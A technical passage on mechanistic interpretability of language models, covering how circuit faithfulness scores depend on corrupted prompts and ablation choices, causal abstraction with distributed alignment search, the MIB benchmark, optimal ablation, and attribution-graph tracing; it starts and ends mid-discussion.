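Here the subtraction would probably have changed little. If every head's output is replaced with its ABC average, no information about Mary or John reaches the last position, so the logit difference should average about zero. The subtraction would matter a great deal with other corrupted prompts. If Mary gives the drink in the corrupted sentence, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it preferred "Mary" in the clean one, so a faithfulness of 0 corresponds to a logit difference of about −3.56.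 A circuit that didn't distinguish the two names would have a logit difference of 0 and therefore a faithfulness of 0.5.

A high score also does not mean that the list of heads is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads. They report that its gap from the full model was 0.1, smaller than the 0.46 for their main circuit.

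### How far do the scores move?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much a circuit's score depends on how researchers replace activations. They identified six choices, including what to replace (whole components or single connections), what to replace it with, and whether to treat each token position separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

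They then scored the IOI circuit again, using the plain ratio to the full model's logit difference. The original 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages, and from keeping each circuit head only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Three changes moved the score:

- Replacing single connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With token positions kept separate, the median was well over 100%, although this version of the test is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed.
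- Using activations from individual ABC prompts instead of averages lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for connections.
- Ignoring the distinction between token positions lowered it.

Averaging over more ABC prompts also gave higher scores. The order of the arithmetic mattered too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio, but taking the ratio for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Some sentences had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the ratio is 30,000%.

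A second example in the paper isolates the zero of the scale. It concerns a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, it got about 33% right, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they used corrupted prompts instead, it got 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that sport. If the full model were always right, a circuit with 50% accuracy would have a faithfulness of 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. (The circuit itself also got 0% with corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the original study, which was looking for the place where recall happens and not for a full circuit.)

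More recent measurements show the same sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues, who compared the IOI circuit with the model's mistakes, also scored several circuits with the normalised formula and three kinds of filler: averages, activations from single corrupted prompts, and constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's. A second comparison uses the docstring task, in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC and Edge Pruning are automated search methods.

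| Circuit | Averages | Single corrupted prompts | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, 8 heads found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

The filler changes which circuit looks better. On both tasks, the circuits found by hand score closer to 1 when the filler is an average, while the automated ones score closer to 1 when it comes from a single corrupted prompt.

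The 0.956 for the IOI circuit is also well above the original 87%. A larger reference set could explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues averaged over only about seven ABC prompts per template. The normalised formula probably doesn't explain it, since the value it counts as zero should already be close to 0 here.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its experiments use activations from corrupted prompts as filler. When the researchers used average activations instead, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B had 0.92. They suggest that circuits become more sensitive to the filler as more of the model lies outside them.

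The choice between components and connections also affects a circuit's score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits that copy a token from earlier in the text. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Is the corrupted prompt part of the task?

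Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of clean prompts doesn't define a best circuit on its own. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the researchers know exactly how it works. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero instead destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

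An earlier study had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, then tested three search methods that swap activations between inputs. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues revised the circuit to exclude connections that a swap cannot detect, and adapted all three methods to work on connections. Each method then recovered the revised circuit perfectly. They concluded that the ablation "partly determines the task."

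They apply the same reasoning to IOI, arguing that researchers should set activations to zero if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and use averages if they take that as given. A reader of their summary post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, pointed out that this depends on what goes into the average, since averages over ordinary web text would also remove the information that a name is due. The reply accepted that the wording was imprecise.

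The argument explains the toy circuit's three scores, but not everything Miller and colleagues measured. For example, the number of ABC prompts in an average has no obvious bearing on what the task is. Likewise, the scores of 0.956 and 0.644 that Zhang and colleagues found for the same 26 heads both come from ABC prompts. A single ABC sentence has its own names, and in their setup often its own places and objects, whereas an average blurs these details. Much of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from irrelevant details. Scores can differ because they address different questions or because one method measures the answer to the same question better than another.

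*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, which adopts Miller and colleagues' view of the corrupted prompt, uses two corrupted versions of each multiple-choice question. One moves the letter of the correct option and the other moves its text. The researchers took the activation at the line break after an option in the clean prompt and inserted it after the option with the same letter in the corrupted prompt. They scored this patch with the faithfulness formula, using the logit of the clean answer as the metric. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the patch scored 0.937 when the letter had moved and 0.178 when the text had moved. In Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.717 and 0.910, respectively. Someone who tested only prompts with moved letters would have overestimated how well the patch performs on moved text in Llama and underestimated it in Qwen.

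The corrupted run doesn't have to come from a second prompt. For refusals, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* uses the same harmful request in both runs and creates the corrupted run by removing a refusal-associated direction from the model's activations. The researchers call the result a "reconstruction circuit" because it depends on those two endpoints and may not be how a refusal normally arises from the input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages over a dataset both to replace activations outside the circuit and to set the score's zero point. A circuit therefore gets no credit for supplying anything that is constant across that dataset.

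### One counterfactual for everyone

If each research team chooses its own corrupted prompts, a new search method can look better than an old one without finding better circuits. *MIB* addresses this by pairing every input with fixed counterfactuals, so all methods are tested on the same pairs. For arithmetic, it might pair "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with "The sum of 42 and 29 is". Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with four models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

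The benchmark uses the normalised formula but doesn't score a single circuit. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. It then computes two numbers:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it favours circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model.
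- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, so it favours circuits that match the model.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, while circuits found by a good method have a CMD of 0.03. Exact patching of each connection gives a CPR of 2.30, so the circuits it finds score more than twice as high as the full model when averaged over sizes.

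*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The fixed prompt pairs made the results easier to interpret. For example, one method that traces whole paths through the model had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Both tests used the same type of corrupted prompt, so the difference must come from how the method works on each model. The organisers found no overall winner, and the best method depended partly on whether they ranked by CPR or CMD.

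A fixed test also favours methods that search in the same way as the benchmark scores. The *MIB* researchers ran attribution patching with three kinds of replacement activation. They scored the GPT-2 circuits with corrupted prompts as filler. They also tried the method on a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the connections directly:

| Replacement used in the search | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Match with the known circuit (1 is best) |
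|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Trained constants | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Searching with corrupted prompts scores highest by a wide margin when the scoring also uses corrupted prompts, as the researchers expected, but scores lowest when circuits are compared with the known circuit. The differences in the last column are small and come from one model, and a more accurate form of attribution patching that used corrupted prompts matched the known circuit best, at 0.81. Still, the large advantage in GPT-2 small must come at least partly from using the same contrast in the search and the test.

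*MIB* acknowledges that the counterfactual largely defines the task. It notes that if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object. A method's high rank therefore applies only to the contrast tested. In the toy model, suppose one method returned head A and another returned head B. A benchmark that flipped *p* would score them 1 and 0, and one that flipped *t* would score them 0 and 1.

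Because the benchmark's corrupted IOI prompt changes only S2, a circuit can leave out everything the model computes before that word without losing any faithfulness. Both measures reward circuits that do well at small sizes, so a method gets a better score by leaving those computations out. The private test set uses new names and objects to test whether a circuit works on other words, but its corrupted prompts still change only S2, so it doesn't penalize the omission either.

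*MIB* includes seven other corrupted versions of each IOI sentence, three of which it uses in a separate track on locating single variables. Researchers could score the same circuits with several of these and see whether the ranking holds. But the formula doesn't work for some of them. Swapping IO and S1 leaves the right answer unchanged, so the fully corrupted model scores about as well as the clean one and the denominator is close to zero. Yet Wang and colleagues found the position signal by using this swap when they patched the S-inhibition heads.

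## How can several contrasts isolate one variable?

A single pair of prompts usually changes several variables at once. For example, switching the giver in an IOI sentence from John to Mary changes the repeated name, its position and the right answer. Researchers can separate these variables by adding pairs that change them in different combinations, as Wang and colleagues did with their six datasets.

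### Testing a hypothesis by swapping its variables

Causal abstraction is a general framework for such tests. Geiger and colleagues proposed it in 2021, with the example of a network that adds three numbers, and set out the full theory in 2025. A test goes like this:

1. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a small causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.
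2. Run the causal model on the clean prompt, but give one variable the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The result is the predicted output.
3. Run the network on the clean prompt, but give the matching activation the value it has on the corrupted prompt.
4. Check whether the network's output is the predicted one.

The swap in step 3 is an interchange intervention, the same operation as noising. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs that pass the check:

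IIA = (pairs where the network gives the predicted output) / (all pairs tested)

Ordinary patching scores measure how far the output moves. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is stricter because the output must change to the specific answer the hypothesis predicts, and must stay the same on pairs where the hypothesis predicts no change.

### Two hypotheses about one IOI sentence

In the clean sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher might find a location that steers the model away from the repeated name. The location may hold the name itself, "John", and the model then outputs the other name. Alternatively, it may hold the name's position, "second", and the model then outputs whichever name is in the other position. Both hypotheses predict "Mary" for this sentence.

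The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts when the location's activation comes from a corrupted sentence.

| Corrupted sentence | If the location holds the name | If it holds the position |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... Mary gave | John | John |
| John and Mary ... John gave | Mary | John |
| John and Mary ... Mary gave | John | Mary |

The sentence "Mary and John ... Mary gave" cannot separate the two hypotheses, although it is an obvious choice because it reverses the right answer. The location now holds either "Mary" or "first". Mary comes first in the clean sentence, so either value should steer the model away from answering "Mary".

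Swapping the two names at the start separates the repeated name from its position. In "John and Mary ... John gave", the repeated name is still John, but it now comes first. Patching a location leaves the answer as "Mary" if the location holds the name, and changes it to "John" if the location holds the position.

However, a location that has nothing to do with the task would also leave the answer at "Mary". To rule this out, the researcher also needs the prompt "John and Mary ... Mary gave", where the name hypothesis predicts a change and the position hypothesis doesn't. With only two names to choose from, no single pair of prompts can distinguish a location that holds the name, one that holds the position and one that holds neither.

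The IIA therefore depends on which pairs we test. Suppose the location really holds the position. If we test only on "Mary and John ... Mary gave", both hypotheses score 100%. If we test on equal numbers of all three pairs, the position hypothesis still scores 100%, but the name hypothesis scores 33%.

### Which part of the activation should be swapped?

A head's output can carry both the name and the position, so swapping all of it would change both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part that holds just one variable. It rotates the activation, which gives the same vector new coordinates, and swaps only a few of those coordinates. It adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the predicted outputs on a set of training pairs.

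*MIB* has a second track that compares DAS with other ways of finding variables. For IOI, it looks for the name and the position in the four S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, using the three corrupted sentences in the table above. Its causal model predicts a logit difference:

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005*P* + 0.768*T*

*P* and *T* stand for position and name. Each is normally 1, or −1 if the swap reverses it. The score is the mean squared error of this prediction, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping the outputs of whole heads.

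These errors are large. A mean squared error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by about 1.4, while reversing the name should change the logit difference by only 1.5. Some of the error must come from ordinary variation between sentences, since the formula gives every sentence the same prediction. But the evidence for where the name is stored is weak. When swapping whole heads, the researchers attributed the name to head 8.10, although head 7.9 alone scored slightly better (2.80). Merullo and colleagues had also used head 8.10 to move a name mover's attention between positions, so it can evidently carry the position too.

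(The benchmark's appendix describes the sentence in which Mary gives the drink as reversing the name but keeping the position, when in fact it reverses both. The mistake seems to be only in the description. With those labels, the averages that Wang and colleagues measured would give a position coefficient of about −0.1, nowhere near 2.005.)

### Options, letters and cities

Multiple-choice questions offer more than two answers, so a single pair can separate more hypotheses. One question in the benchmark is "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", with the options (A) gray, (B) black, (C) white and (D) pink. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the correct option (fourth), then looks up its letter (D). The table shows what the model should answer after a swap, depending on what the swapped location holds.

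| Options in the corrupted prompt | Holds the position | Holds the letter | Holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C | D |
| E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | D | L | D |
| E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | C | F | D |

Moving the right option without changing the letters can't separate position from letter. Changing only the letters can, but patching a location that holds the position then gives the same result as patching an irrelevant one. When both change, patching should give a different result for a location that holds the position, one that holds the letter, and an irrelevant one.

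Another task uses facts about cities, with prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", and its variables are the city's country, continent and language. Half of the clean prompts ask about the variable being swapped, so the answer should change to match the other city. The rest ask about something else, so the answer should stay the same. Swapping the whole activation tends to fail on this second group because it replaces everything the model has stored about the city.

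*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports a competition on this track, in which one team entered two methods. Both extend DAS with non-linear steps during training. The table gives IIA in Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Whole activation | DAS | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) |
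| Letter of the right option | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 95 (100) |
| City's continent | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| City's country | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| City's language | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

The 100% for swapping the whole activation is expected. At the end of the last layer, the activation at the final position determines the next token, so swapping it always transfers the letter. The averages over layers are more informative, and DAS does much better on them. On school science questions with the same two variables, DAS averaged 74% for the position and 88% for the letter. Sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than individual neurons.

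The competition entries improved most on the facts about cities but did not improve on the carry. The team submitted nothing for IOI or the science questions.

### A carry that was probably a tens digit

In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so we carry one and the answer is 42. The hypothesised variable is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. Patching in its value from a sum without a carry should change the answer to 32.

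Some corrupted prompts changed whether there was a carry but kept the tens digits of both numbers, and the others were random sums. DAS seemed to find the variable at the last token in Llama's middle layers with the first kind of prompt, but it failed completely with the random sums.

A small example suggests why. Suppose the location holds the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry.

| Corrupted sum | If the location holds the carry | If it holds the answer's tens digit |
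|---|---|---|
| 11 + 23 = 34 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 |

When the tens digits of the numbers being added stay fixed, the carry determines the tens digit of the answer, so the two hypotheses make the same prediction. In random sums, the carry alone no longer determines that digit. *MIB* concludes that DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer. The 54% in the results averages over both kinds of pair, so it doesn't mean that DAS half succeeded in finding the carry.

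Llama may not use a carry, or it may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. The researchers hoped that more flexible methods would show which is true.

### Why explore with narrow contrasts and confirm with wide ones?

Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with narrow contrasts and confirming with wide ones, since the two stages have different purposes. In exploration, the researcher patches one component at a time to learn what each carries. If the prompts differ in only one respect, a component that shows an effect must carry that difference or something computed from it.

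Narrow contrasts also help offset the tendency of denoising to find too few components and of noising to find too many. When the clean and corrupted prompts are more alike, less remains corrupted during denoising, and noising can break the behaviour in fewer ways.

Confirmation is meant to check whether the proposed circuit is missing anything important. A narrow contrast tests this poorly because most components have nearly the same activation on both prompts. Noising everything outside the circuit then changes almost nothing, so a circuit could pass with large parts missing.

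The carry example shows that a wide test can also reveal that a variable was mislabeled. Even the narrowest contrast changes everything computed from the altered property, so pairs that changed only the carry also changed the tens digit of the answer. A wide test needs many pairs in which the variables change independently. A single pair that changes a lot is not enough. For example, having Mary give the drink changes the name and the position together, so it cannot separate their effects.

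Narrow contrasts are easy to construct for the docstring task. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) used several kinds of corrupted prompt to find the task's eight-head circuit. Suppose a function's definition lists the arguments "load", "size", "file" and "last", and its documentation has described "load" and "size" so far. The next argument to describe is "file". Predicting it correctly depends on both how far the documentation has got and which name comes next in the definition.

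Changing "load" and "size" in the documentation to unrelated words removes the information about how far the documentation has got through the list, but leaves "file" in the definition. Changing "file" to "text" in the definition changes the right answer but not the place in the list. A head that tracks only the place in the list should respond to the change in the documentation but not to the new name, while a head that copies the name to the output should respond to the new name. Changing all the names at once would affect both heads, so it wouldn't distinguish them, but it would be a better check that the finished circuit contains both.

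### Choosing an answer and finding its letter

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses a similar pair of contrasts to study when a model settles on a multiple-choice answer. It tests the hypothesis that the model first picks an option and only later binds it to a letter. The experiments use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with science questions and simple questions about colours.

They began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from an activation. In the middle layers, a probe could identify the correct option at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". They then reassigned the letters without moving the text of the options. At the line break, the same type of probe still identified the position of the correct text but not its new letter. Close to the answer, it identified the new letter but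 not the position.

Probes show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers took the part of the clean prompt's activation that the probe reads and patched it into corrupted prompts. In these prompts, either the letter or the text of the correct option had moved. The patch had a negligible effect at the line break, and the effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket just before the answer.

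Only the prompts with moved text can test the early choice. If only the letters change, the right option stays in the same place, so a signal for its position is the same in both prompts and patching it can't change anything. Moving the text changes the position, but the patch still had a negligible effect. The evidence for the early choice therefore comes mainly from the probes, while the evidence for the late signal is causal.

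*MIB* provides some of the missing evidence. In Gemma-2 2B, swapping the position of the right option worked in the middle layers, first at that option's letter and then at the last token. This supports the idea that the model represents the position separately from the letter at some stage, but not that it does so at the line break, where the probes found it.

The researchers also patched a single direction that marks whether an option is correct. They inserted it after the option with either the same letter or the same text:

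| Model and corrupted prompt | Same letter | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, moved letter | 0.870 | −0.01 |
| Llama, moved text | 0.747 | −0.281 |
| Qwen, moved letter | 0.450 | 0.047 |
| Qwen, moved text | 0.380 | −0.003 |

They take this as evidence that the signal is tied to the letter, but a simpler explanation is that it marks correct options, whatever their letter. Such a signal would produce much the same results. The option with the right text is correct in both prompts, so the mark after it should be nearly the same in both, and inserting it should change little. The option with the same letter is correct in the clean prompt and wrong in the corrupted one, so inserting its mark makes a real difference.

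### Can a flexible alignment fit any variable?

DAS searches for coordinates that make the hypothesis succeed, so its success may reflect the search more than the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced DAS's rotation with a reversible map of any complexity. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task.

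One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently complex map can assign it whatever value the hypothesis requires and convert that value back into an activation that gives the predicted output.

In practice, such maps succeeded even with networks that can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI whose variable records whether the first or the second name repeats. Their most complex maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained Pythia models, which have no IOI algorithm to find.

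In the same study, the map failed when the researchers repeated the test with different names in the training and test sentences. It had evidently learned something about particular names. Testing with new names is therefore a useful check, though passing it doesn't prove that an alignment is right.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. In Pythia-410M, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps.

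The restriction would be a problem if language models stored important variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but knew of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. The competition results also give little reason to prefer complex maps, since the more expressive of the two entries did about as well as the simpler one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* calls for extra checks that more expressive methods find variables the model actually uses.

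But linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the absurd hypothesis that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A simplified version of the paper's argument uses two numbers, *g* and *n*. Let *g* be +1 for "man" and −1 for "woman", and let the model output "is" when *n* is positive and "are" when it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so *n* = 1 for each, and *g* has no effect on the verb.

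We can also describe the same activation with two new coordinates, *u* = *g* and *v* = *n* − 2*g*. For "man", *u* = 1 and *v* = −1. If we swap in *u* = −1 from "woman" and keep *v* fixed, converting back gives *g* = −1 and *n* = *v* + 2*u* = −3, so the model says "are". The swap produces the predicted output by linking a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Swapping the whole activation would not mislead us here, because it gives *g* = −1 and *n* = 1, and the model still says "is".

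Sutter and colleagues found such an alignment for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. The same kind of map aligned the carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. The carry alignment appears to be spurious, even though it is what the benchmark's researchers hoped a more flexible method would find. Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average.

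Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this test alone doesn't prove that the model ignores those coordinates. But the researchers could also use the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no algorithm for carrying would do.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had earlier raised a similar problem, warning about alignments that exploit directions the rest of the model ignores. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real representation may partly overlap with such directions, so using them doesn't make an alignment wrong. That defence is harder to apply to gender and verbs, where the two directions carry unrelated information. For the number of the subject, a genuine variable, Sutter and colleagues found that singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs, before any swap.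 In the spurious cases, by contrast, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

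## Do methods without a corrupted prompt avoid the choice?

Several methods explain what the model does on the clean prompt alone, without using a corrupted prompt. They still have to compare a component's activation with some baseline to measure what the component contributes.

### Replacing an activation with a constant

Ablation compares the activation with a constant. In the toy model, where *m* = 2*p* + *t*, head A carries *p*, head B carries *t*, and head C adds 4 to both names' scores whenever a sentence calls for a name. The table shows what happens on the clean prompt when we replace each head's value with zero or with an average. Each average is over sentences that call for a name, and a property that varies is +1 in half of them. C doesn't affect the logit difference, so C's column uses the right name's score instead.

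| Replacement value | A (logit difference) | B (logit difference) | C (right name's score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Average where only *p* varies | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average where only *t* varies | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average where both vary | −2 | −1 | 0 |

For A and B, the averages give the same pattern as the three corrupted prompts, but the effects are half as large because an average lies halfway between the two values. Choosing the reference set therefore also chooses the contrast, as with the averages over ABC prompts. Zero ablation does find C, but it can't show which property a head carries.

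Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that harms the model least. For a component A and a set of prompts *x*, this is

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(output on *x* with A set to *a*, normal output on *x*)

Here *L* measures how far the two outputs differ. Li and Janson argue that replacing an activation can do damage by deleting information and sometimes also by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing a name mover's activation with one from a sentence about Alice removes its support for "Mary" and adds support for "Alice". They want to measure only the deletion. No constant can carry information about a particular prompt, so if one constant does more damage than another, they attribute the excess to spoofing.

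They tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components also had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from patching in prompts with unrelated names, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

But the best constant depends on the prompts used to find it. If a component has the same activation on all of them, that activation is the best constant, and using it changes nothing. Over IOI sentences, the best constant for head C is 4, so optimal ablation misses C just as mean ablation does.

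C also shows a problem with the argument about spoofing. Setting C to zero takes 4 points from both names, while setting it to its best constant takes none, so by Li and Janson's reasoning the whole loss would be spoofing. But those 4 points are part of why the model produces a name at all. The 11.1% figure fairly measures wasted damage only if we take it as given that the sentence calls for a name.

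The best 1,000-connection IOI circuit that Li and Janson found had 32% less error when they filled in the rest of the model with optimal constants than when they used activations from corrupted prompts. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier methods suggested. But some of the improvement may come from the constants, which can supply any contribution that the omitted components make on every IOI sentence.

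### What does an attribution graph compare a feature with?

Attribution graphs start from a single prompt and a chosen output. To build them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement network that uses features to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each feature ideally responds to something recognisable, such as the word "digital", and only about a hundred are active at any position in the text. For the chosen prompt, they added correction terms so that the replacement matched the original model exactly, and they froze the attention patterns. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph, which they can trace back from the output to the words of the prompt.

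The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature or output *t* is

contribution = *a*ₛ × *w*

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of its connection to *t*. Apart from the sign, this is the difference-times-gradient formula with a corrupted activation of zero. The graph therefore compares each feature with the same feature switched off.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 2, so its contribution in the graph is 6. If the feature is off on the corrupted prompt, patching it also has an effect of size 6. If its activation is 3 on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but its contribution in the graph is still 6.

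Zero is a more natural comparison for a feature than for an attention head, because most features are off most of the time. In some cases, the choice between zero and a counterfactual prompt hardly matters. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored a model's own MLP neurons against zero and against their activations on a counterfactual prompt. The two methods ranked the top 50 neurons identically, and their top 1,024 had 944 in common. We would expect this if the important neurons were mostly close to zero on the counterfactual prompt.

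The graph can show features that patching would miss because they are active on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model answers "basketball" to the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path started from "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of several sports. Another started from Jordan's name and favoured basketball over football. Replacing Jordan with a footballer would leave most of the first path unchanged, so patching between the two prompts would find mainly the second.

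This also makes the graphs large, and Ameisen and colleagues leave some necessary but uninteresting features out of their simplified diagrams, such as those indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. One more systematic method they suggest is to exclude features that are active on every prompt in a family. That would remove whatever the prompts have in common, which patching also misses.

The researchers also needed pairs of prompts to find features that matter because they are off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features by default. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and they expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

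### Tracing attention in a single run

Because the attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph for an IOI sentence could show that information came from the word "Mary", but not why the name movers attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take a different approach, called ACC++, which needs one run of the original model and no replacement network:

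1. Choose an output, such as the score of the right name, and find the components that affect it directly.
2. For each attention head among them, split the input that determines where it attends into contributions from earlier components.
3. Remove these contributions, starting with those that most increase attention to the chosen word, until that attention falls below a threshold.
4. Repeat for the earlier heads whose contributions had to be removed.

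For IOI, the threshold is 2.5/*d*, where *d* is the number of tokens the head can attend to. This is 2.5 times the attention each token would get if attention were perfectly even. With 15 tokens, even attention gives each token 6.7%, and the threshold is 16.7%. The calculation that ranks the contributions also starts from even attention. ACC++ therefore explains why a head attends to "Mary" more than to the other words in general, whereas patching with ABC prompts explains why it attends to "Mary" given that hers is the name that isn't repeated.

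As a result, ACC++ finds signals that ABC prompts hold fixed. In one sentence about Justin and Daniel, five MLP layers and an attention head marked "Justin" as a proper noun. A matching signal at the final "to" then increased the attention that two name movers paid to "Justin". An ABC prompt has a proper noun in the same place, so patching would largely miss this. (A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. In a separate automated test, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small distinguished a signal's strongest examples from random text, so any single label could be wrong.)

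ACC++ produces a separate circuit for each prompt, so Franco and colleagues could look for families of similar circuits. They started with 3,000 IOI sentences in 15 wordings, with the names in both orders, and traced those the model got right. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object came first or second. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither wording nor name order separated them cleanly.

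Name mover 9.9 appeared in the typical circuit of both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked Kelly as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 sent the name mover a matching signal. When the indirect object came first, the name mover used more general cues about sentence structure.

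The groups differ in the same way as the prompts Wang and colleagues created by swapping the first two names, which exposed the position signal. Franco and colleagues didn't have to choose that swap in advance, but they still had to compare prompts to find the groups. The groups could only reflect properties that varied among their sentences.

### The choice of output, and the choice of test

Tracing also requires choosing a target. The usual attribution graph starts from several likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, while *Circuit-Diff* (2026) starts from just one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) starts from a probe's score for a concept instead of a token. Each target produces a different graph from the same run.

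In an example from Franco and colleagues, the prompt is the sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card" followed by its French translation, cut off after "une", just before the last word. Gemma-2 2B gives "carte" (card) a probability of 98.95% and "lettre" (letter) 0.41%. The researchers traced these two words separately. The last column below subtracts one trace from the other, counting parts missing from a trace as zero.

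| Source | Contribution to "carte" | Contribution to "lettre" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "une" itself | 1.84 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Two heads attending to "card" | 4.09 | 0 | 4.09 |
| MLPs 20, 22 and 23 | 8.52 | 0 | 8.52 |
| MLP 24 | 6.23 | 8.36 | −2.13 |
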